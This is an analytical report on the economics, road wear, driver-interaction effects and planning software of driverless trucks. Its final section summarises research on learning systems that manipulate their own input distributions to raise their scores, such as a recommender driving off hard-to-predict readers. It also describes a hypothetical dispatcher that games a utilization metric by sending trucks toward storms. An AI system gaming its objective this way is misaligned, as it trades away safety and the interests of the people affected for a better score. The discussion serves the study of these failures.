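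The model assumes too long a stop. With the 10 hours off that federal rules require, a lone driver would take about 23 hours to make the 600-mile trip. Urgent loads often travel with two drivers who take turns, which already removes most of the delay. Both corrections make the gain smaller, but it still begins at roughly the distance one person can drive in a day.

Dallas to Houston, the country's busiest driverless corridor, is about half that distance, so by this reasoning driverless trucks save no time on a single trip there. In Huang and Kockelman's earlier model, human drivers likewise remained dominant up to about 250 miles. The companies chose Interstate 45 because they could show there that the trucks worked. Aurora's 1,000-mile lane from Fort Worth to Phoenix fits the economics better, and its opening may be an early sign of the shift toward long trips.

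### Does Houston gain or lose?

In *How Will Self-Driving Vehicles Affect U.S. Megaregion Traffic?*, Huang, Kockelman and Quarles (2020) worked on a smaller scale, assigning traffic to individual stretches of road in the Texas Triangle, the 66 counties around Dallas–Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio and Austin. They used land-use forecasts for 2040. Their model loads trips onto the network, calculates how much each road slows down, and lets travelers and shippers choose again with the new travel times.

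With self-driving cars and trucks in use, the share of road links carrying more traffic than their capacity rises from 4.6 to 9.6 percent. Many of the most overloaded links are along Interstate 35, the road to Laredo. Cars cause most of the increase. Automobile mileage grows 47 percent, partly because the study assumes that people make 15 percent more trips. Truck freight grows by more than 5 percent in seven of the 15 classes of goods, led by coal and chemicals, and the new truck trips run mostly between Houston and the other big cities. The study assumes that a driverless truck costs 1.5 times as much per mile as a human-driven one, because of its equipment and a trained attendant. Trucking still grows, largely because of the formula above.

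In Huang and Kockelman's national model, by contrast, the value of goods leaving Houston by truck falls 11 percent, and Dallas and San Antonio lose a little too. The disagreement seems to come from what each model holds fixed. The Triangle study keeps the amount of freight that each zone sends and receives close to an official forecast, so cheaper or more convenient trucks can only take goods from rail or change which zones trade with each other within those totals. In the national model, a buyer in Ohio can switch from a supplier in Houston to one in Oregon. Huang and Kockelman still expect more trucks to pass through Houston on the way to somewhere else, so Interstate 45 could get busier even if the city itself ships less.

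### Trucks without a home

Yang (2022) argues in *(Don't) Take Me Home* that truck drivers' desire to go home affects where freight is cheap. California has many resident truckers, who will take a low price for a load that brings them back. Massachusetts has few, so shippers there must pay extra to attract drivers who live elsewhere. Yang estimates that this preference lowers the average price of shipping out of California by 9 percent and raises the price of shipping out of Massachusetts by 9.6 percent.

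In Yang's model, each trucker chooses every morning between hauling a load to some destination and taking the day off, and receives a bonus for each day that begins at home. To estimate the bonus, Yang combined prices from a large freight marketplace with records of 3.2 million roadside inspections in 2019, which show how far trucks travel from the state where they are registered. If drivers didn't care about being home, inspectors in Massachusetts and California would see the same mix of home states among trucks. Trucks instead cluster near their home states, which implies that truckers value a day at home at about $93, nearly half of an average day's wage.

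A driverless truck earns no such bonus. Yang removed it, cut the cost per mile by 25 percent and doubled the daily driving time to 22 hours:

| Change | Freight prices | Shipments |
|---|---|---|
| No preference for home | −7.7% | +4.1% |
| Lower cost per mile | −14.0% | +7.6% |
| Longer driving day | −7.2% | +4.0% |
| All three | −28.6% | +16.3% |

Trucks then move from states with many drivers to states with few. Mileage grows most in the Northwest and the Northeast. Long trips tend to cross these regions, and many of them begin or end there in a state short of drivers. Nationwide, trucks drive 2.27 billion more miles a year.

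The forecast assumes a fixed number of trucks, so it leaves out the possibility that cheap freight might draw new carriers into the market or put existing ones out of business. It also assumes that a driverless truck can work equally well from any location. Yang concedes in a footnote that maintenance may tie trucks to a base, and at present the tie is strong. Volvo Trucks describes an inspection of more than 120 points before every load, which needs trained staff at the place of departure. For now, driverless trucks may be more tied to a base than human drivers are. A human trucker can spend a night in Boston and find a load in the morning, but today's driverless truck can't work where its operator has no staff.

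### Trade between states

Taejun Mo and four colleagues at the University of Illinois approached the question through trade statistics. They put the saving in transport cost at 35 percent, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Self-driving trucks will redraw US economic map*. Their tool is a gravity model, so called because trade between two places grows with their size and shrinks with the cost of getting between them. A poster by the same team, Dall'Erba, Ridley and colleagues' *The Impact of Driverless Truck on National and State-level Trade*, gives the core of the equation. For each kind of good, trade X depends on transport cost T as

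X = exp(β₀ + β₁ · ln T + …).

The coefficient β₁ is negative and differs from good to good. For illustration, a 35 percent cut in T would raise trade by 24 percent if β₁ were −0.5 and by 54 percent if it were −1. The increase is smaller in the full model because a state's competitors also get cheaper transport. States gain different amounts mainly because they produce different goods.

The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The interstate trade effects of autonomous trucks* (2026), puts the added trade at 40.3 percent of GDP in Mississippi and 5.9 percent in Florida, with the largest dollar effects in Texas and New York. Mississippi would not become 40 percent richer, because trade statistics count the full value of a shipment each time it crosses a state line, so steel that leaves a state and returns as an axle counts twice. For exports alone, the university's summary lists Mississippi,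 Kentucky, Arkansas, Kansas and Iowa as the fastest growing, and California, Texas, Illinois and Pennsylvania as the largest in dollars.

Mo told the university that if the trucks all take the most efficient route, "they're all going to go through this one route", and the road will wear out faster. This is Mo's expert opinion, not a result of the model, which predicts trade between states and leaves out the roads. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a crowded road gets slower and some trucks then do better on another. The Triangle study accounts for this effect. But a driverless truck has fewer alternatives than a human driver, who can take any parallel highway when an accident closes the interstate. The truck can use only the roads in its ODD, so Mo's prediction is more plausible where the software covers few roads.

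### South first, north later

The studies point to different parts of the country, partly because each lets different things move.

| Study | Cost of a driverless truck | What can change | Where growth is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Kockelman | 25 to 75% lower | Suppliers; rail or truck | West Coast; California to New York |
| Huang, Perrine and Kockelman | 40% lower, no overnight stop | Suppliers; rail or truck | Trips of 500 to 1,500 miles |
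| Huang, Kockelman and Quarles | 50% higher | Rail or truck; which zones trade | Houston to other Texas cities |
| Yang | 25% lower, twice the daily range | Where trucks work; whether shippers use them | Northwest and Northeast |
| Mo and colleagues | Transport 35% cheaper | Trade between states | South-Central states and Midwest, in percent |

Yang predicts traffic growth far from the roads where companies now gather their evidence, which is the most awkward result for anyone validating a truck. Yang also modeled the transition in three stages, based on a projection by the consultancy Deloitte. In the first stage, driverless trucks operate only in a belt of states from Oregon and California down to Texas. The second adds snowier states as far east as Virginia, and the third covers the whole country. In each stage, a quarter of the trucks based in the permitted states become driverless.

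In the first stage, the price of shipping rises almost everywhere, although the new trucks are cheaper to run. Prices change little in California and Texas and rise most in the Midwest, because the driverless trucks that replace those carrying loads to Chicago can't leave the Southwest. In the second stage, prices fall in the states that have driverless trucks and rise in those that don't, and in the third they fall everywhere. The early losses depend on the assumption that driverless trucks replace existing ones. If companies add driverless trucks in Texas and keep the old ones running, Chicago is no worse off. The exercise also shows that confining a fleet to one region sacrifices much of its value, which gives its owners a commercial reason to expand north.

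As freight traffic spreads north, driverless trucks would encounter more snow. This is an inference from Yang's results, which forecast where mileage will grow. Yang remarks separately that snowy highways may be harder to automate, but the main forecast assumes driverless trucks can drive everywhere. A truck validated for Texas weather would be outside its ODD on a snowy pass in Washington State, and re-averaging its Texas results would not show how it performs there.

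Driverless trucks save the most time on long trips, but those are also the trips on which they are most likely to meet conditions outside their domain. A 1,000-mile winter route might have four stretches, each with a 10 percent chance of snow on a given day. If those chances were independent, the whole route would be clear on 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of days, and a truck that can't drive in snow would have to wait or stop early on the other 34 percent. Real weather comes in large systems, so the stretches tend to be snowy on the same days and the truck would lose fewer days than this.

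### Are the fleets too small to matter?

A skeptic could reply that these effects are remote because driverless trucks are still rare. In October 2026, Herger (2026), in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, still described them as a rarity worth filming on public roads. In August, the prospect of a hundred of them was enough for a trade-press headline, Knutsson's *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs* (2026). Yang's extra 2.27 billion miles a year are about 5,000 times the total driverless distance Aurora had covered by the end of June.

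This rough estimate for Interstate 45 assumes that a rural stretch carries 10,000 trucks a day in both directions combined. That is a round figure, not an official count, and readers can substitute the state's count for a particular milepost. The estimate also assumes that each driverless truck makes two one-way trips a day and that the entire fleet runs on this road, which overstates the number of driverless trucks there because Aurora also serves other routes. The last column gives the number of driverless trucks a car would overtake over the whole 240 miles if the car drives at 70 mph and the trucks drive at 60, evenly spaced around the clock.

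| Driverless trucks | Trips per day | Share of truck traffic | Overtaken per car trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 200 | 400 | 4% | 4.8 |

The skeptic is right about traffic when there are only 25 trucks, because a half-percent difference is smaller than the normal variation in freight. Most of those trips also replace a human-driven truck, so they add nothing to the total. Even the 200 trucks Aurora hoped to have by the end of 2026 would hardly change congestion. But the fleet may keep growing. Aurora expects its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner.

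The driverless share of truck traffic can also be higher in quiet hours than the daily average. If only 150 trucks pass in an hour in the middle of the night, the 17 or so from a driverless fleet of 200 make up 11 percent of them. A motorist who overtakes five driverless trucks on every trip to Houston also has many chances to learn how they behave, long before they make up a noticeable share of the traffic.

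The size of the fleet hardly matters for the trucks' own test record, because the exposure distribution counts only the fleet's miles. Suppose an operator has 25 trucks that each drive 500 miles a day, 20 of them on Interstate 45 and five on the desert lane to Phoenix. If it moves ten trucks from Interstate 45 to the Phoenix lane, Interstate 45 loses 20 truck trips out of 10,000, too few to show up in traffic counts. But the desert's share of the fleet's miles rises from 20 to 60 percent, so an incident rate measured under the old mix no longer describes the fleet.

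## How does a fleet change the road surface and the behaviour of other drivers?

Driverless trucks that run on only a few highways may also use only a narrow strip of each lane. Human drivers drift a little to the left and right, so their tires roll over a fairly wide band of asphalt. This spread in a vehicle's sideways position over many passes is called lateral wander. Software that always steers for the center of the lane puts nearly every wheel in the same place, which changes how the road wears over the years. Other motorists may also change how they drive near the trucks, and this can happen much sooner than the changes in the road.

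### How much do automated vehicles wander?

The best-known figures for how much automated vehicles wander within a lane come from *Optimizing the Lateral Wandering of Automated Vehicles to Improve Roadway Safety* (2019), a report by Safe-D, a research center that includes Texas A&M and Virginia Tech. The team ran Texas A&M's experimental automated vehicle, which was not a heavy truck, along a straight mile of test road at 20 mph and recorded its lateral position three times a second. The standard deviation ranged from 30 to 75 mm. The team compared this with 250 mm for human-driven trucks, a figure taken from the national pavement design guide. Automated vehicles therefore wander, in the report's words, "at least 3 times" less than human drivers.

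Both sides of that comparison are uncertain. A loaded truck at 65 mph may wander more than the test vehicle did because of crosswinds, curves and a trailer that doesn't follow the tractor exactly. Safe-D called for measurements on heavy trucks at higher speeds. The figure for human drivers also varies between sources. A Hungarian paper, *Finite Element Modeling of Different Autonomous Truck Combinations* (2026), uses 150 mm and cites field data for it. With that figure, the automated vehicle's path is only two to five times narrower than a human driver's.

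### From a narrow path to a rut

To estimate the damage, Safe-D put the wider of its measured spreads, 75 mm, into a Texas pavement design program. The runs differed only in wander, and all simulated a road in Austin with eight inches of asphalt, carrying 30 million standard axle loads over 20 years.

| | Human drivers | Automated, steering for the center | Automated, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
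| Sideways spread | 250 mm standard deviation | 75 mm standard deviation | Even over 1.05 m |
| Months until cracks cover half the wheel path | 228 | 178 | 265 |
| Months until ruts are 7.5 mm deep | 157 | 96 | 194 |

Steering for the center shortens the road's fatigue life (the time until cracks cover half the wheel path) by 22 percent. Ruts reach 7.5 mm, the team's safety limit, 39 percent sooner.

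The report also says that ruts become 30 percent deeper, but this figure is less certain. The journal version of the study, *Optimization of Lateral Wandering of Automated Vehicles to Reduce Hydroplaning Potential* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2019), says that ruts become 13 percent deeper and reach the critical depth 30 percent earlier. It also says that the pavement's fatigue life falls by 20 percent, which is close to the report's figure.

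These numbers all come from a model, but an appendix to the Safe-D report describes a physical test at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. A machine rolled a loaded pair of truck tires at 4 mph over real asphalt that heaters kept at 104°F. In one run the wheels followed the design guide's human pattern, and in another they stayed within four inches. The narrow pattern produced 57 percent more rutting under the same total load. That confirms the direction of the model's result, but four inches is much narrower than the spread at a standard deviation of 75 mm, where 95 percent of passes cover almost 12 inches. The test is closer to the Texas vehicle's steadiest runs, which had a standard deviation of 30 mm.

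If a highway agency resurfaced the road each time cracks reached the limit, faster cracking would shorten the time between jobs from 228 months to 178, so the agency would resurface about 28 percent more often. The trucks would then encounter more work zones, a condition that Aurora was still validating in 2026.

### From a rut to a film of water

Ruts become dangerous when rain fills them. Most roads slope slightly to one side so that water runs off, and a wide rut drains better than a narrow one of the same depth. Safe-D estimates the deepest water in a rut as

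water depth = rut depth − ½ · rut width · cross slope.

It assumes that ruts are 0.9 m wide under human drivers and 0.6 m wide under automated vehicles. If both are 7.5 mm deep on a road with a 1.5 percent slope, the wide rut holds 0.75 mm of water and the narrow one holds 3 mm. According to standard formulas, a tire would then hydroplane (ride up on the water and lose contact with the road) at 64 mph in the wide rut and 48 mph in the narrow one.

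Safe-D presents this as a lower safe speed for automated vehicles, but any car that drives in the narrow rut meets the same water. The formulas also assume a worn tire at 24 psi, which is closer to a car tire than to the truck tires in the Virginia test, which ran at 110 psi. Tires at higher pressure lift off at higher speeds, so cars would generally lose their grip first. Rana (2021), in *Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Pavement Distress & Road Safety*, likewise calculated the risk for a standard tire because it is more vulnerable than a truck tire.

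The truck's main added danger may therefore be a car that spins in front of it. A developer that validated its trucks in rain on fresh asphalt could find years later that the same rain leads to more incidents. The change would be slow, since even a road with only automated trucks takes eight years to reach the 7.5 mm limit in the simulation. Human-driven trucks in the same lane would keep the ruts wider, so the 48 mph figure is an extreme case.

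### Weight and tires

The Hungarian study divides a stretch of road into about 257,000 small blocks and calculates the strain in them as a truck passes. It compares four trucks, three kinds of tire and three steering patterns: no wander, a human-like spread, and an even spread across 40 cm. According to the abstract, the even spread reduces rutting damage by 36 percent and fatigue damage by 28 percent on average. However, the conclusions give the 28 percent as the effect of changing tires, and other passages give different reductions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

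A truck's weight can affect road damage more than its steering does. In this model, rutting damage grows with strain to the power of 4.477, so 10 percent more strain causes 53 percent more damage. The heaviest truck, a platoon leader weighing about 110,000 pounds, does far more damage than an ordinary 80,000-pound truck, even when it spreads its path evenly across the lane. A new type of single wide tire reduces the damaging strains by 38 percent compared with the usual pair of tires, though part of that reduction comes from assuming that the new tire presses evenly on the road.

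The model leaves out temperature changes and does not cover roads that carry both human-driven and automated trucks. It is also weak evidence that an even spread is better than human driving, because it calculates the strain at only three positions and so omits the nearly one in five human passes that stray farthest from the middle.

### Steering to spread the wear

The precise steering that causes this problem could also solve it if the operator gave each trip its own offset, such as 20 cm left of center on one run and 15 cm right on the next. Each truck would still drive straight, but the fleet would use the lane evenly. In Safe-D's simulation, the road lasts 16 percent longer before it cracks and 24 percent longer before it ruts than it does with human drivers.

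That result assumes the trucks use all the space available. A lane is 3.6 m wide and a truck about 2.55 m, which leaves 1.05 m, so at either extreme the side of the truck would be above the lane marking. Some of that space has to be left for mirrors, gusts of wind and errors in the truck's estimate of its position. If the operator keeps 30 cm clear on each side, only 45 cm is left for programmed wander.

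A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take a single tire 250 mm wide and count how often it covers the middle of the wheel path:

| Steering pattern | Passes that load the middle of the wheel path |
|---|---|
| Human, 250 mm standard deviation | 38% |
| Human, 150 mm standard deviation | 60% |
| Automated, steering for the center (75 mm) | 90% |
| Automated, even over 1.05 m | 24% |
| Automated, even over 0.45 m | 56% |

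With a 30 cm margin, programmed wander is still much better than steering for the center. But it is better than human driving only if human drivers wander as little as the Hungarian study assumes. Narrowing lanes to save money because trucks steer precisely would remove the room they need to wander, so TTI, Texas A&M's transportation institute, advises road authorities to keep lanes at their present width or widen them.

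The effect also depends on the share of trucks that are automated. Cars matter little because damage rises with roughly the fourth power of axle load. The earlier estimate for a fleet of 200 on Interstate 45 was that 4 percent of the trucks would be driverless. If all of those steer for the center, the middle of the wheel path takes about 5 percent more loads than before, using the design guide's figure for human wander. If half of the trucks were driverless, it would take about two thirds more. In Safe-D's simulations of mixed traffic, a larger automated share likewise makes the road wear out sooner if the trucks steer for the center, but later if they spread out.

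A small fleet therefore has time to adopt programmed wander before it does much damage, but its operator has little reason to, because the operator would take on the risk of driving nearer the lane markings while the highway agency saved the money. Running at night may be an easier way to reduce wear, because asphalt is softer when it is hot. Rana calculated that moving truck traffic to cooler hours reduces rutting, and driverless trucks can switch to those hours more easily than trucks with drivers.

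### How drivers react to automated cars

No published study appears to have measured how motorists follow, overtake or cut in front of a heavy truck with nobody at the wheel. The closest evidence comes from automated cars, truck platoons (groups of trucks that follow one another closely under automated speed control) and driving simulators.

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest roadside experiment, conducted for the federal road-safety agency on Maryland highways in 2019. The researchers drove a Cadillac that had a hands-free driver-assistance system but was not driverless. Sometimes the car was plain, and sometimes it had "self-driving" signs and a pod on the roof to make it look driverless. An observer in the back seat watched 3,758 drivers pass, while cameras and radar recorded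 the vehicles ahead and behind.

| Behavior of other drivers | Plain car | Car with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to pass | About 4.5 seconds | 5.5 to 6 seconds |
| Looked at the car for more than 2 seconds | 3% | 30% |
| Moved a lane farther away while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Followed closely (under 1 second for at least 20 seconds) | 11% | 12% |
| Cut in closely (under 0.6 seconds), as a share of vehicles entering the lane ahead | 12% | 13% |

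The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. People stared at the car and gave it more room, but they didn't clearly take advantage of it. Staring is a hazard, since earlier research links crashes to glances of more than two seconds away from the road ahead.

Real traffic around Waymo's automated cars gives a somewhat different result. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of the Waymo car, found in Waymo's published recordings, with 3,172 cut-ins ahead of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of a human driver. Among cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 m.

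The effect is small (0.22 standard deviations), and the danger is less clear than the gaps suggest. In 91 percent of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the gap was not closing when the other car entered the lane, usually because that car was going faster. Gaps under 5 m were also rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1 percent of cut-ins against 14.4 percent. Alhuraish and colleagues add that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create the openings. Drivers could then be responding to the available space, regardless of whether software is driving.

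In a hypothetical example, a truck travelling at 65 mph keeps a three-second gap, or about 87 m. A car that moves into the middle of that gap leaves the truck 41 m, or 1.4 seconds. If the truck slows by 1 m/s to restore its gap, it spends about 46 seconds closer to the car than it was designed to be. Where cars cut in more than once a minute, the truck would hardly ever have its full gap. Each cut-in delays the truck by only about a second and a half, so the problem would barely show in the schedule.

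Smaller studies also suggest that some people take advantage of automated cars. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 Dutch drivers in a controlled setting with a car that only appeared to drive itself. The drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car. *It's just another car driving* reports interviews from American cities where driverless cars operate. People most often described being more cautious, letting the cars pass, and waving or gawking at them. Some also described cutting the cars off or slowing them down, though the interviews don't measure how often this happens.

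Evidence on following distance is also limited. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an analysis of recorded traffic in which people left shorter and steadier time gaps behind automated cars than behind human drivers. It adds that there are even fewer studies of lane changes.

### Trucks in the simulator

The most relevant truck experiment is *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 63 people used a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each drove a 12.7 km stretch of motorway four times, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the surrounding traffic. As the share of automated trucks rose from 20 to 80 percent, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent.

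Chen and colleagues attribute this to a change in which vehicles people followed. Drivers spent 8 percent of their following time behind a truck at the lowest share and 48 percent at the highest, and they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars. The gaps behind each type did not change significantly, which suggests a change in the mix of conditions rather than in behavior within each condition.

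Drivers may also have changed their behavior. At the lowest share, they followed too closely 29.4 percent of the time behind cars and 16.0 percent of the time behind trucks. If those two rates had stayed fixed while the mix changed, the total would have fallen to about 23 percent, which is roughly half the drop the team measured. The rest reflects slightly longer gaps behind both cars and trucks. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but a study of this size could have missed a modest change.

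The experiment can't isolate the effect of automation because every truck in it was automated. People may keep their distance from anything 15 m long, although field studies cited in the paper found that drivers follow vans and trucks more closely than cars. Virtual-reality headsets also make distances look shorter, and the participants were mostly young students. Even the lowest share of trucks tested was many times higher than the share of driverless trucks on any Texas highway. The rate of near-collisions from behind did not change with the number of trucks, so the longer gaps brought no measurable gain in safety.

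Platoon studies add some evidence about how drivers respond to long vehicles they can recognize as automated. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes a simulator experiment by Sultana and Hassan in which 42 people merged near truck platoons. When the platoons were recognizable, the drivers' time-to-collision (the time until impact if nobody changes speed) was 20 percent longer, and they drove more smoothly. In another experiment described in the paper, faster platoons were harder to overtake and led more drivers to take risks. These results may not apply to single driverless trucks, because a platoon blocks more of the road and its trucks may have people in them. The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024) noted a gap in research on how car drivers behave near platoons.

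Results from cars may not carry over to trucks either. A truck needs more room to stop and does more harm in a crash, so a driver who would squeeze in ahead of a robotaxi may hesitate in front of an 80,000-pound tractor-trailer. The median cut-in ahead of the Waymo car also happened at about 32 mph, roughly half of highway speed. Developers therefore can't get a usable figure for cut-ins on Interstate 45 from these studies, and the earlier example of drivers learning to cut in remains hypothetical.

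### Novelty and habit

Some reactions fade as people get used to driverless vehicles, while others appear only after people learn what the vehicles do. A study of first encounters mostly captures the reactions that fade. Jenness and colleagues drove in a part of Maryland where nobody was testing automated vehicles in 2019, and they think the vast majority of the drivers they observed had probably never encountered one.

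One of their results suggests that drivers reacted to more than novelty. The car looked the same throughout except for a sign on the back, which read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". Of the drivers behind it, 10 percent followed too closely when the sign read "ON" and 14 percent when it read "OFF", so they seem to have reacted to the meaning of the sign. But the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this difference could be due to chance.

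In an early pilot study by TRL, a British transport research laboratory, most participants treated an automated vehicle like any other because they knew too little about it. A few felt more confident about pulling out in front of it. TRL expected some drivers to adapt as the vehicles became common. Later studies in cities with automated cars found both smaller gaps and deliberate cutting-off, which fits that expectation. These studies don't establish a trend, because they used different roads, vehicles and measures.

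Even in a short experiment, drivers' growing familiarity can look like an effect of automation. In the simulator study by Chen and colleagues, drivers shortened their average gap by 0.13 seconds with each drive, or about 0.4 seconds from the first to the last. That is as large as the difference between the lowest and highest shares of trucks. The researchers varied the order of the drives and corrected for it, but a company comparing its first month on a highway with its sixth can't vary the order.

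Motorists on Interstate 45 have had little chance to learn how Aurora's trucks behave, because the fleet was small and usually carried an observer until mid-2026. The rate at which drivers cut in front of the trucks in that period could be lower than the rate once commuters know the trucks well.

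## What happens when planning software chooses the conditions the trucks meet?

A driverless fleet takes years to change the road surface and probably months to change how motorists drive, but its planning software can change overnight the conditions its trucks meet. The software accepts or refuses loads, quotes prices, sets departure times and assigns a truck to each trip. These decisions also determine which roads the trucks use, at what hour and in what forecast weather. If a company replaces its planning software, the driving software has to handle a different mix of trips, even though the driving software itself has not changed.

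Researchers have worked on such planners for years. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) describes a program that simulates possible futures, estimates the chance that a fleet would take a given load, and commits to the load if that chance is high enough. In *PassGoodPool* (2020), simulated driverless vehicles in New York learn where to wait for passengers and goods. They are rewarded partly for keeping the number of vehicles in use low, which raises utilization, the share of time each vehicle spends earning.

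### A dispatcher and a storm

Utilization leaves out most of what makes a trip difficult, though it is natural to reward because a driverless truck's main advantage is that it can keep working. In a hypothetical example, trucks leave Dallas for Houston every hour and take four hours. Forecasters expect rain that is too heavy for the ODD to start along the whole road at 6 p.m. and last six hours, and the error in their timing has a standard deviation of one hour. The operator's only rule is that a truck may not leave if it would arrive after the rain is forecast to start.

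| Departure | Expected arrival | Time in hand | Chance that the storm comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | 3 p.m. | 3 hours | 0.1% |
| Noon | 4 p.m. | 2 hours | 2.3% |
| 1 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 1 hour | 16% |
| 2 p.m. | 6 p.m. | None | 50% |

A cautious human planner sends the last truck at noon. A program that maximizes utilization also sends trucks at 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. If the 2 p.m. truck gets through, it delivers a load that would otherwise have waited in the yard. If the storm arrives at 5 p.m., the truck waits beside the road until 11 p.m. and reaches Houston at midnight. A truck held in the yard would leave at 11 p.m. and arrive at 3 a.m. So by the program's measure, getting caught in the storm is better than waiting in the yard for it to pass, however likely the storm is.

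The two extra trips raise the expected number of trucks that meet the storm from 0.024 to 0.68 per storm day, about 28 times as many. Over 30 such days a year, that is about 20 encounters instead of fewer than one. Every truck leaves inside its ODD, and the program breaks no rule. But the driving software must now detect worsening rain and find a safe place to stop about 20 times a year, which it hardly ever had to do when engineers collected the evidence for its safety case.

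Tighter connections have a similar effect. A truck that makes four-hour trips with two-hour stops between them completes four trips a day, or five if the program cuts the stops to 48 minutes. Suppose that swapping trailers and inspecting the truck takes at least 45 minutes. A two-hour stop can then absorb a one-hour morning delay, but a 48-minute stop recovers at most three minutes of it, so every later trip that day runs most of an hour late, perhaps into the evening rush. The program can also gain time by shortening the inspection.

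Human dispatchers may also be tempted to schedule trips close to the ODD's limits, but a human driver can see bad weather and object. A driverless truck lacks that check unless the operator puts a limit on dispatch in its place. Better driving software doesn't remove the incentive to schedule trips near the limits. If a developer extends the ODD to heavier rain, fewer trucks have to stop, which favors scheduling trips closer to the new limit.

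Planning software can also make the conditions trucks face easier than those in testing. A program that is heavily penalized for late deliveries will avoid any road where trucks often stop. No published study appears to have measured whether planning software makes conditions easier or harder for a driverless fleet.

### Selective feedback

A planner that avoids difficult trips creates a different problem, because it learns only from trips that take place. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that alter what they predict, gives the example of a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The bank sees repayment data only for the loans it approved, so it never learns which of the rejected applicants would have repaid. This is called selective feedback. A carrier that refuses loads similarly has no record of how those trips would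 have gone.

Suppose a fleet starts serving 100 docks. One visit in five brings a long delay at 80 of them, and three in five at the other 20. The software has no data on which docks are worse, so it sends a truck to each dock twice and then refuses all loads from any dock that caused a long delay both times.

| | Good docks | Bad docks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of two delays in two visits | 4% | 36% |
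| Refused after two visits | About 3 | About 7 |
| Still served | About 77 | About 13 |

The software still sends trucks to 13 bad docks, but later visits will show that they are bad. It has also ruled out three good docks, and it will never correct that error because no truck goes back to them. Over time, most of the remaining mistakes will be good docks wrongly ruled out.

This costs the carrier some revenue. It also deprives whoever maintains the safety case of evidence, because the fleet gathers almost no miles on the roads the planner excludes. The fleet's overall record looks good partly because the hardest trips are missing from it. If a new contract later obliges the carrier to serve those docks, the fleet will have no more experience of them than it had after the first two visits.

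Experience does correct overly optimistic predictions, but on a highway that experience may be a crash. Suppose the program in the storm example learns from a year of departures at noon or earlier. Nearly all of those trips were uneventful, so a crude model would predict that leaving on storm days is safe. The record contains no 2 p.m. departures, so the program can learn whether they are safe only by sending trucks at that hour.

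Freight companies can fill part of the gap. According to McKinsey's *Code and cargo*, established brokers keep records of both the deals they closed and the rates customers declined. A broker can therefore learn from a refused price, but can't tell from the record how the trip would have gone. To learn that, a carrier has to accept some loads within the ODD that its software would refuse.

### Learners that change their own inputs

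In both examples, the planner alters the data that it and the driving software receive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning program would do this because it improves its score. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, which makes it a kind of endogenous shift. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an earlier version of the paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019.

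The main example is a news site that scores its software on how well it predicts clicks. The software can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

To find out which training methods lead to the second strategy, the team built two very small tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number normally has variance σ² and the second has variance 1, the expected squared errors per round are

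honest prediction: σ² + 1

steering the data: 0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25.

With σ² = 1, a program that deliberately mispredicts the second number cuts its total error from 2 to 1.25. Doing so increases its error in that round and reduces it in the next, so a program that minimizes only its current error should never mispredict deliberately.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

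| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately, but a program that always defects averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The team set the program to count only reward from the present round, so the intended behavior was to defect. Cooperation would mean the program was giving up reward now to create better conditions for itself later.

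Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed once the team added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Failures were more common when populations were large and replacements were frequent. The team changed only this outer selection process and kept the same scoring rule.

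Krueger and colleagues found two explanations for the failures. The first is that an outer process may evaluate results over a longer period than the learner does. When they replaced the copying step with REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method, the failures appeared only if REINFORCE added up rewards over more than one round. The second is correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to receive the benefit of that earlier choice when its actions are compared. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, can fail for this reason without any outer process. In three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, although the team had set it to ignore future rewards.

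The team also built a simulation of the news site in which showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Any recommender would therefore have changed the simulated readers, but population-based training increased the change. It made the software accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training, though only above 60 percent accuracy.

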